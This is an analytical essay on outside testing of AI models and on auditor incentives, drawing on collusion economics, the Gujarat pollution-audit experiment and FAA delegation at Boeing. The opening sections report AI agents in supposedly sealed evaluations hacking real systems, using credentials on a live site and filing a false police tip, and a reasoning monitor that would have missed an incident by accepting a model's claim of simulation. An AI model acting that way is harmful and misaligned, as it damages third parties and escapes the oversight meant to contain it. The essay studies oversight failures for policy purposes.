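The same problem weakens the wider search a little. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The search of 481 million transcripts did find that incident again, so its method can catch such cases. But Claude was reviewing Claude's own behavior, and the finding that nothing else was as serious would be more convincing if it came from a reviewer with different weaknesses.

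In October Anthropic disclosed further cases from other evaluations and from its staff's use of Claude, as reported in ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. In one, Claude sent an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder to a police tip line, which filtered it out as spam. Anthropic judged their effects minor, but it learned of the cases only because it had extended its search to tests that intentionally allowed internet access.

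### Why four customers did not make four checks

The four developers each decided separately to have an outsider test their models, but all four hired the same company. According to its spokesperson, all the incidents then public came from the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once, and here the safeguards were the developers' separate decisions to use outside testing. A regulator who counted contracts would have found four developers under outside scrutiny without seeing that they all relied on one company.

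Irregular measured four developers' models, but there was only one check on whether the test environment was sealed, and Irregular made it. If each developer had hired a different contractor with its own equipment, an error by one would have been little evidence of errors by the other three. With a shared environment, the chance that all four tests are faulty is close to the chance that one is.

A shared set of tests lets people compare models. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, for example, reports that no model the company had tried had fully solved its scenarios. But comparison does not reveal a fault that affects every model in the same way. If an open connection let models look up useful information, it could have raised all of their scores without creating a discrepancy for anyone to notice.

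Well-known customers can make this worse, because each developer could take the other three as a sign that somebody had inspected the machines. Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, which Irregular controlled. Although the customers shared a contractor, each could have added a separate check by testing the connection beforehand or watching the logs while the tests ran.

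OpenAI's statement shows that a developer can keep depending on a contractor after the contractor's error comes to light. OpenAI cited Irregular's investigation for the finding that OpenAI's model had used credentials to operate the real site. It also relied on Irregular to say that the problem was over and that there was no known harm beyond that site's own data. OpenAI may have examined its own records too.

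Other customers may be worse off. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a contractor that discovers a faulty set-up three months later could tell a customer if that customer's tests had used it. The contractor can answer only if it recorded which set-up each test used. Otherwise, a customer without its own logs may never find out.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which include confirming before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and monitoring the model's actions and network traffic while it runs. These precautions are sensible, but the contractor carries them out. A developer that has only the contractor's word for this is better protected but still has no second channel of information about the evaluation.

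### Irregular's account and its critics

By 7 August the public knew that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reports that he asked the company whether they were the only ones. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". Irregular later confirmed that it had informed the affected developers, including Google, in late July, so it already knew of a fourth when it declined to answer.

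Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and refusing to answer is different from lying. Its own mid-August report is harder to defend. Irregular wrote that it had timed the report "to follow public comments from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly for another month. Later in the report, Irregular referred to allowing "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which was closer to the truth, but most readers would have concluded that three developers were involved.

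Irregular also argued that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because the problem came from a single evaluation scenario. That fits the case of the matching name, which occurred in tests of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. But according to Anthropic, each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario and a different victim, which makes them hard to count as one event even if they share a cause.

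Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the same objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also noticed that Irregular had attributed the matching name to an oversight, to the domain's obscurity and, among its lessons, to the possibility that a new domain appears after the test is written. Irregular promised to keep rechecking names, which would mainly help with the last of these. Woodward's broadest complaint was that outside readers could not check anything in the report because it gave neither dates nor a total number of incidents.

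Some of the criticism went too far. Irregular states in its published report that it ensured the third parties were notified, although The Record wrote that it had not said whether it had notified them. Woodward thought Irregular had contradicted itself by calling the disclosures one issue and then describing internet access as a problem in many incidents. Irregular's comment about internet access may have referred to incidents at other organisations, of which there were several that summer.

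Irregular said it missed the problem because logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary alarms go off constantly. It also said the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This explains why the problem was hard to find in the logs, but it is a weaker excuse for not testing the connection, because traffic leaving a supposedly sealed environment is a warning sign whatever the model is doing.

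Lahav also said at the London conference that the fix was simple and that Irregular had made it "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day the intrusions were discovered, since some were already months old. Bloomberg noted that he had still disclosed few technical details.

### An ordinary mistake at a popular contractor

Constantin reads the affair as a failure of supplier management, and there is a good case that the error itself was ordinary. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called sealing a test environment a matter of "basic control measures". A small contractor with one customer could have made the same mistake.

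An organisation without many clients can also lose control of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own evaluation in late July with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and OpenAI says AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

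The comparison is more informative about detection than about concentration. AISI found its problem in three days, while Google's incidents went unnoticed for about two months and Anthropic's earliest for about seven months. The AISI agents may have left more obvious traces, so the gap doesn't prove that AISI's monitoring was that much better. But AISI had security staff watching the network separately from the researchers running the test, which gave it a second way to find evidence.

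Developers' reliance on the same contractor made the consequences of Irregular's error worse. One fault affected four developers, and one company had the most complete list of who had been affected. The remedy also affected many customers at once, because Irregular reportedly cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Lahav and AISI both argue that some realistic tests need internet access, so developers that rely on Irregular for those tests lost them at the same time.

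However, a shared contractor can spread a warning quickly. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If OpenAI had used another company with a similar fault, that company would have had to recognise its own problem from Anthropic's public report, and it might not have looked. The evidence suggests that with four contractors, one error would have reached fewer developers and one company's silence would have hidden less, but it doesn't show that there would have been fewer incidents in total.

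The inquiries that followed also share an investigator. METR worked with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, on the Hugging Face breach and is also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it described both episodes as near misses. A successful intrusion at METR could expose the confidential records of more than one developer.

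## Why a monitor may withhold what it finds

Irregular apparently warned its other customers soon after it learned of its own error, but a monitor can also find a problem and not report it. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1980s using models with three parties. A principal wants a task done properly, an agent does the task, and a monitor (often called a supervisor or an auditor) watches the agent and reports to the principal. These models help work out how much the principal must pay for honest reporting to be in the monitor's interest, and how the agent will behave if the principal pays less.

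The principal is whoever needs the information. When a regulator relies on an auditor's report about a developer, the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. When a developer hires a contractor to test its own model, the developer is the principal, because it wants to know the truth. If the public also wants the results, the public is a second principal and the developer becomes the agent. The contractor can therefore have good reason to be frank with the developer but little reason to be so with anyone else.

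### Tirole's engineer and worker

Much of this work starts from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, final version 1986). In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The firm can count the parts but cannot judge their quality in time to adjust the worker's pay, so it has an engineer check a sample and report the number of faults.

If the firm could see all dealings between the engineer and the worker, it could get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a flat salary. He would gain nothing by lying, and the firm could pay the worker as if it had inspected the parts itself.

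This stops working once the two can trade favours in secret. The worker earns less for each fault the engineer reports, so he would give up some pay to have a few left out. An engineer on a flat salary has no reason to refuse. Tying the engineer's pay to his report doesn't help either, because he can falsify the count. The two will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total, then split the money. Tirole concludes that such a supervisor is "completely useless" and that the firm would not hire him. The engineer becomes useful again if the firm can see something related to quality, such as customers' complaints, and make his pay depend on it.

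In this literature, collusion is any arrangement in which monitor and agent both gain by withholding evidence from the principal. It need not involve a bribe or even a conversation. Tirole expected most of the favours to be non-monetary. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found in studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly that foremen usually sided with their workers, so managers struggled to learn what was happening on the shop floor.

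Tirole also argued that long relationships make such arrangements easier to sustain, and he saw this as a reason firms use outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts. A contractor that has tested one developer's models for years will know the systems well, but the two will also have learned what to expect from each other.

### The price of an honest report

Later versions of the model give the monitor less freedom to lie. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, describes a simple version, published by Tirole in 1992, in which the monitor sometimes finds hard evidence that it can hide but cannot forge. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard evidence and a subjective assessment as an example of soft evidence. In AI testing, a network log that shows a model entering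 a real company's system would be fairly hard evidence. A contractor could delete the log but would have trouble forging one that matched the victim's own records.

If hiding the evidence is worth B to the agent, the agent would spend up to B to keep the monitor silent. But a favour is usually worth less to the monitor than it costs the agent, because it has to be disguised. For example, a developer might order $50 million of testing it doesn't need, on which the contractor makes a $10 million profit. If k is the share of the favour's cost that reaches the monitor (0.2 in this example), the most the developer would offer is worth kB to the monitor.

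A monitor that reports the evidence gets a reward, w, from the principal. It may also lose R in future business, from this developer and from others that would prefer a quieter contractor. Baliga's version leaves out this loss, but it matters when companies choose who checks them. The monitor does at least as well by reporting if

w − R ≥ kB, or w ≥ kB + R.

With B at $50 million, k at 0.2 and R at $6 million, the reward must be at least $10 million plus $6 million, or $16 million. At $15 million, the monitor would be left with $9 million after its lost business. The developer could spend $46 million on a favour worth $9.2 million to the monitor, and both would be better off than if the monitor had reported. (If the favour is itself a future contract, that contract should not be counted again in R.)

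Most auditors earn the same fee whatever they find, which makes w zero. The monitor is then $6 million better off staying silent, even if the developer offers it nothing and doesn't know the evidence exists. This is the most worrying case in practice, because there is no deal for an investigator to uncover. How much business honest auditors lose is an empirical question. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, researchers tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

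The share k also determines whether a monitor is worth hiring. Suppose a job will cost a supplier either $6 million or $10 million, with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which. The job is worth $20 million to the principal, so without a monitor it does best to pay $10 million every time. Now suppose the principal hires a monitor who has an even chance of finding proof when the cost is low. The supplier would lose $4 million if the proof came out, so if k is 0.2, the principal must pay the monitor 0.2 times $4 million, or $0.8 million, for each discovery. The principal's average bill falls from $10 million to $9.2 million, excluding the monitor's ordinary wages. If k were 1, the principal would have to pay the monitor the full $4 million and would save nothing.

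Two common arrangements in AI raise k. One is an integrator that reports on a system it also runs. It doesn't need to bribe anyone, so it keeps the full value of its silence and k is 1. A reward for honesty would then have to cover the whole $50 million. No customer would pay its supplier that much to report its own problems, so the customer has good reason to read the logs itself.

The other arrangement is ordinary repeat business. A developer has to buy testing from somebody, so giving the next contract to a friendly contractor costs the developer almost nothing, while the contractor gains the full profit from it. Baliga assumes that a favour never benefits the monitor more than it costs the agent. That assumption is wrong when the favour is a contract the developer would have signed with someone anyway, and in that case $16 million is too low.

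### What suppression does to the agent's conduct

A monitor's silence matters most through its effect on the agent, which will behave worse if it expects the monitor to protect it. Let g be what the agent gains from a violation, q the probability that the monitor finds evidence of it, c the probability that the monitor suppresses what it found, and F the penalty if the evidence comes out. The expected penalty is q(1 − c)F, so an agent that cares only about money will comply if

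q(1 − c)F ≥ g.

If q is 0.6, F is $100 million and g is $40 million, a monitor that never suppresses evidence creates an expected penalty of $60 million, and the developer complies. If the monitor suppresses half of what it finds, the expected penalty falls to $30 million, which is less than g, and the developer breaks the rule. The principal can tolerate suppression of up to one third of the findings without any change in the developer's conduct, but slightly more than that moves the developer from full compliance to none.

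The number of violations a monitor reports is therefore a poor guide to its honesty. In this example, the honest monitor reports nothing because the developer commits no violations, while the dishonest one reports 30 percent of violations and may look tougher. A regulator that saw only the reports would have trouble telling whether a monitor had deterred violations or withheld them, and might well reward the dishonest monitor.

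The condition assumes that the monitor's silence costs the developer nothing. If the developer has to spend $40 million on favours each time the monitor suppresses something, a violation costs it $42 million on average (0.6 times the average of $100 million and $40 million), and it complies after all. An expensive bribe therefore deters much as a fine does, though the money goes to the monitor. Silence weakens deterrence most when it costs the developer nothing, as when a contractor stays quiet to protect its chance of renewal.

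A monitor can also protect an agent by not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes the usual agreement to misreport a finding from an earlier agreement in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In the condition above, the earlier agreement lowers q instead of raising c, with the same effect on the developer. If q falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected penalty is again $30 million. But the monitor has no evidence to hide, and its staff can truthfully say they found nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Automated log searches may meet that test, but weeks of work by scarce specialists will not.

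### Why larger penalties can disappoint

With half the evidence suppressed, raising the penalty F from $100 million to $140 million lifts the expected penalty from $30 million to $42 million, which is enough to make the developer comply. However, the larger penalty also makes the monitor's silence worth more to the developer. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) analysed this problem in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, for shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. The more the manager stands to lose, the larger the bribe he may offer, and the more the shareholders have to spend to prevent collusion.

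In the example, raising the penalty by $40 million raises the reward that the monitor needs by $8 million. If the principal doesn't pay the extra reward, more monitors will stay silent. A small increase in suppression would undo the benefit of the higher penalty, because the developer goes back to breaking the rule once the rate rises from 50 to 53 percent.

Kofman and Lawarree find that maximum deterrence is not in shareholders' interest, even if punishments can be unlimited and audits are free. They also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. A regulator that kept penalties low would therefore have honest auditors but no influence over anyone's behavior. It would do better to raise the penalty and the auditor's reward together.

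The model includes an internal auditor, which costs nothing but may collude, and an external auditor, which is expensive but never colludes. The best contract may combine them by sending in the external auditor at random. Suppose the internal auditor suppresses half of its findings and an equally skilled external auditor replaces it in one audit out of three. The share of findings reported rises from one half to two thirds, and the expected penalty returns to $40 million. The principal gets compliance for a third of the cost of using the external auditor every time, provided the developer can't predict which audits will be external.

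Kofman and Lawarree assume, rather than show, that the external auditor is honest. A contractor that a developer chooses, pays and can drop is outside the company, but it has the same incentives as the internal auditor in their model, and it isn't free. An overseer with no contractual tie to the company is closer to their honest external auditor.

Some monitors will be honest without a reward, out of professional pride or fear of disgrace. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal who cannot tell which auditors are honest. To deter collusion, the principal must reward every auditor for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. If it doesn't, the dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. Whether the rewards are worth paying depends on how many auditors are dishonest. In the example above, if one auditor in ten would suppress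 evidence, the expected penalty is still $54 million, and the principal can save the money. Withholding the rewards is only safe if the principal knows roughly how many auditors are dishonest, and nobody has measured this for AI auditing, where few audits have taken place.

### Dividing the work among monitors

Economists call an overseer captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider a regulator that may identify with the industry it regulates. In their model, a public hearing acts as a check by giving advocacy groups a chance to change the proposed rule. How much this helps depends partly on how effective the groups are. A consumer group that sees only the regulator's summary of an AI audit would have little basis for challenging a proposed rule.

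Another approach is to split the regulator's tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that this can protect against capture even if every regulator is self-interested, because each has less discretion to abuse and competition between them makes collusion cheaper to prevent.

A regulator with half the facts may not know how much its silence is worth to a developer. Suppose one regulator's silence is worth $50 million to the developer if the other regulator has found nothing, but only $20 million if the other has found something too. A regulator that doesn't know which is true can ask for no more than $20 million if it wants to be certain the developer will accept. With k at 0.2, the principal then needs to pay that regulator $4 million for an honest report, compared with $10 million for a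 single regulator that knew everything.

This depends on the regulators being cautious. Laffont and Martimort's result holds only for offers that the agent would accept whatever its circumstances. A bolder regulator might demand the full $50 million and risk a refusal. Dividing the information also has a practical drawback in AI monitoring, since some misuse is visible only to a monitor that can see all the records. Giving one body the test results and another the usage logs would do less damage than giving each of them half the logs.

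Felli and Hortala-Vallve describe a way to break up collusion using information that leaks while two parties discuss a secret deal. The informed party may reveal what it is hiding during that discussion. If the principal compensates the other party for refusing the deal and reporting what it heard, the informed party has more to fear from starting the conversation. Rewarding a contractor's employee for reporting an improper offer would work on the same principle, but it would not address a contractor that keeps quiet without being asked to.

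### Why not watch the agent directly?

Although monitors are easily tempted, a principal can still be better off with one. In *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, Strausz (1997) models a principal and a supervisor who have equally good monitoring tools. What each sees is private, and nobody can make a binding promise to monitor, yet the principal gains by delegating the monitoring.

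Delegating monitoring is worthwhile partly because a principal can be tempted to misreport what it finds. If a firm promises a worker a bonus for good work and inspects the work itself, it can save the bonus by claiming that good work was bad, and the worker knows this. A supervisor who doesn't pay the bonus has no such motive, so the firm can make promises that the worker will believe. Strausz calls this the commitment effect. Delegation also gives the principal better control over everyone's incentives, which he calls the incentive effect. Collusion weakens the commitment effect because it limits how large the principal's rewards can be, but the incentive effect still makes delegation worthwhile.

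A company that deploys AI faces similar temptations. If the managers who chose an AI system also read its logs, they have a reason to treat each fault as minor, since a serious one would reflect badly on them. Hiring an outside monitor is therefore sensible even if the company could do the work equally well. But Strausz compares monitors who can see the same things, so his result does not support giving up the company's own access to the logs after hiring a monitor.

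### Paying AI auditors for vigilance

Honest monitors still have to be good at their work, and good AI auditing is expensive. *Both eyes open* (2024), by Paolo Bova and co-authors, models a market in which a government wants AI companies to use private auditors but cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. The paper compares two ways of paying auditors. Under "adversarial incentives", the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

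The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies. A good auditor detects unsafe conduct 60 percent of the time in the main example, and a poor one never does. The auditor chooses its quality first. The companies, which are racing to bring a new AI capability to market, see that choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Over many rounds, auditors and companies tend to copy their most successful peers.

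Good auditors lose 1 unit of profit without government support, while poor ones break even. The government pays 1.2 units. These figures give the following average profits.

| What the companies do | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, revocable payment | Poor auditor, revocable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
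| Take precautions only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies learn to behave this way. Under the bounty, a good auditor scares its clients into taking precautions, so it catches nobody and loses money. A poor auditor breaks even, although its clients are unsafe. In the long run no auditor invests in quality, and companies act as if there were no auditors. With the revocable payment, an auditor keeps its money only if its clients are safe, so the good auditor keeps the payment and the poor one loses it.

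Vigilant incentives work imperfectly even in the model. When every company takes precautions, poor auditors earn more than good ones, so some auditors let their standards slip and unsafe conduct returns. When no company takes precautions, good auditors lose money under either scheme. The revocable payment would have to exceed about 2.8 units to make good auditing profitable then, and payments that large lead to more auditing where the risk is too low to justify slowing companies down. Combining the bounty with the revocable payment made the results worse.

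Bova and his co-authors also cut the number of auditors from 50 to about 10, which did not change their results. Paying auditors helped less in a market with 10 AI companies. Neither finding gives much reassurance about relying on a single contractor, because the model leaves out secret favours and faults that auditors share.

Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out when an auditor has missed something, and the model assumes that it always does. If the government discovers only a quarter of the failures, a poor auditor keeps three quarters of its payments on average, and the payment needed to make good auditing worthwhile rises from 1 unit to 4. At the model's payment of 1.2 units, the government would have to discover at least 83 percent of what poor auditors miss. A government that learns of incidents only through its auditors cannot run this scheme, and the paper recommends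 that governments keep a strong capacity to monitor the AI market themselves.

The reporting condition requires only that the monitor get more for reporting evidence than for hiding it. The bounty w, a reward for bringing in evidence, can create that gap, but the principal can also create it by making concealment costly. Suppose the contractor that needed a $16 million reward faces a one-in-four chance that someone else will expose the hidden evidence, and would then lose $40 million in repaid fees and cancelled work. Silence costs it $10 million on average. Silence is also worth less to the developer, which can spend only $37.5 million on favours, worth $7.5 million to the contractor. The reward needed for honesty therefore falls to $3.5 million.

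That is a large saving from a second source of information that works only a quarter of the time. It also suggests that a steady fee to pay for the search, combined with a heavy loss for a monitor that hides what it found, would be a better contract than a bounty. A government using vigilant incentives doesn't need to know whether an auditor was dishonest or incompetent, because it takes back the payment in either case.

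### Where AI departs from the models

Evidence about AI behavior often needs interpreting, although the simplest models of monitoring assume it doesn't. Anthropic's transcripts showed clearly that Claude had entered real systems, but the company still revised its judgment of how recklessly the model had behaved. A contractor that wanted to please a developer could hand over every transcript and choose the milder interpretation, and the principal would find it very hard to prove bad faith.

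Soft evidence also allows a monitor to exaggerate. If a regulator pays $16 million for a report of danger and can't check it, a contractor that found nothing has a reason to report danger anyway. To prevent this, Baliga proposes that the monitor and the agent report separately and at the same time. If their reports differ, the principal pays neither. If both report the fact that is bad for the agent, the monitor gets its reward, and if both report nothing, the agent keeps the benefit. Given the cost of secret favours, the two can't gain by lying together, so the principal gets the truth and pays the same as it would with hard evidence.

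The scheme is clever but fragile. Honest reporting is stable if the agent and the monitor each expect the other to be honest. But if each expects the other to report nothing, the agent does best to report nothing, and the monitor gains nothing by reporting alone. The scheme also requires the agent to know what the monitor knows. A developer may not know what an outside tester found in its model, in which case a difference between their reports wouldn't mean that either had lied.

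Timing also matters when the evidence is soft. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) models a supervisor and an agent who can make secret deals both before and after the agent acts. In the model, the supervisor is useful only if the principal appoints it before the agent acts. If a company hires an assessor after an incident to give an opinion on decisions already made, that opinion may therefore have no value in this model. The assessor could still recover logs or other hard evidence, which the model leaves out.

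Penalties may be too small for an auditor's honesty to affect a developer's conduct. If a developer gains $40 million from a violation and the fine is $30 million, the developer will break the rule even if the auditor reports every case. The auditor might be honest, since there is little to gain from its silence. A developer can lose more than the fine, because bad news may delay a launch or drive away customers. But those losses usually depend on the public or customers hearing the news, so a report that goes only to the developer's managers is much less of a deterrent.

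The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the principal can judge the report. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, shareholders can write a contract that depends on the auditor's report. A hospital board that receives 80 pages on a transcription model may not know whether the tests were the right ones, and so can't reward good work or punish bad work. Tirole's remedy was to tie the monitor's pay to an outcome the principal can observe directly. An insurer can do this with a claims assistant, because customers who get wrong answers will complain within weeks. The remedy doesn't work for rare, catastrophic failures, because the first outcome the principal sees may be the disaster it hired the monitor to prevent.

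## How the choice and payment of an auditor affect its reports

In the models of collusion, an auditor holds back bad news if the company it checks can reward or replace it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this prediction on working auditors in Gujarat, India. For two years they stopped about half of a group of industrial plants from choosing and paying their own environmental auditors, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

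### The audit market in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send their report to the plant and the board.

The Gujarat High Court, which created the system, had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. But the board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use, so it gave most of them only a cursory review and was unlikely to catch auditors who filed false ones.

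Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the readings they reported. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. Plants that chose their own auditors said they paid 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors told the researchers that 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300) would buy a report.

### What the researchers changed

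The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the engineers would repeat.
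- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements under both sets of rules.

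### Reported pollution and measured pollution

The figures below, worked out from the study's estimates, give the percentage of readings within the legal limit.

| Pollutants | Old rules, auditors | Old rules, back-checks | New rules, auditors | New rules, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85 | 56 | 67 | 62 |
| Water | 81 | 54 | 65 | 55 |
| Air | 90 | 59 | 70 | 73 |

Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old rules and by 5 under the new ones, a fall of about 80 percent. False reports about air pollution seem to have disappeared, but about two fifths of the exaggeration about water pollution remained.

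In the old reports, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between three quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. If plants had been adjusting their boilers to stay just under the limit, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor that wanted only to protect its clients had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors had probably measured nothing and written down a number that would pass.

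The new rules changed how the same audit firms behaved, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over the whole experiment, they found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if the plant was under the new rules.

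These results have some weak points. The plants back-checked under the old rules may not be typical, because the researchers chose many of them for having auditors who also worked under the new rules. And about three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year under either set of rules, so the board got no audit information about them that year, however honest the auditors were.

### The effect on pollution

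About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

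The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which stayed above the limit. These plants were the most likely to be penalized. The board threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit.

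The same team also tested more frequent government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, says that retired staff of the board roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year. The board cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. This preliminary result doesn't prove that honest audits work better than extra inspections, but it suggests that inspecting more often is not enough if a penalty remains unlikely.

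Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new audit rules at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution, and that the cost figure omits some of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Why no single part gets the credit

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required more plants than the researchers had.

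The parts probably also depended on one another. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the fee at 24,000 rupees, honest auditors would have lost money on most visits. If they had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money, or passed some of it back to the plant, and gone on inventing readings. If they had only added back-checks, plants could still have hired auditors with a reputation for leniency. Together, the changes meant that auditors could report honestly without losing business and ran a real risk of exposure if they didn't.

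There is some evidence that the bonus affected reports. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the comparison was not randomized, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed. Back-checks probably affected reports too. At plants under the old rules, auditors were more accurate when engineers had recently checked another of their clients.

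A government copying the Gujarat experiment for AI might find the central pool easiest to set up and leave out the back-checks, but the experiment did not test a pool without them.

### Familiar auditors and suppliers that pay

Many global brands use auditors to check working conditions in the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did, and when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

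Repeat auditors may go easy on managers they have come to know. Even honest auditors may look for the problems they found last time and overlook new ones. Every audit in the data came from the same firm, so the finding concerns individual auditors rather than firms. A developer could therefore keep a contractor that knows its systems but ask for different staff. But less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so replacing an experienced auditor with a novice could make the audit worse.

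The study relies on existing records, and neither auditors nor payment arrangements were randomly assigned. A factory may have fewer violations on the second visit because it fixed those from the first. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories. Statistical adjustment can reduce such differences but cannot rule out unrecorded ones. The finding about payment is persuasive because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which chose at random which plants kept control of their auditors. The finding about repeat auditors has no such support. Gujarat's three-year limit already forced plants to change audit firms, but the reports were still false.

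### When the checker works for the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do part of the safety certification of new planes, which goes further than letting a company choose its auditor. At Boeing these employees, known as authorised representatives, acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the transportation committee of the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months.

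According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the arrangement and documented several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the plane safer. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate design changes. The FAA had only one source of information about whatever these employees checked on its behalf, and that information came through Boeing.

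FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House report quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). This is regulatory capture, and hiring more experts would not have cured it, because the FAA already had people who understood the problem and its managers sided with the company against them. Critics of delegation often point to a separate and real danger, that an agency loses its expertise when it hands over the work, because engineers who stop doing the checks stop learning from them. After enough years the agency has to believe what the company tells it.

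Staff of the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), so the inquiry was official but not neutral. The report also blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers and a lack of openness by its management, so delegation was one cause among several.

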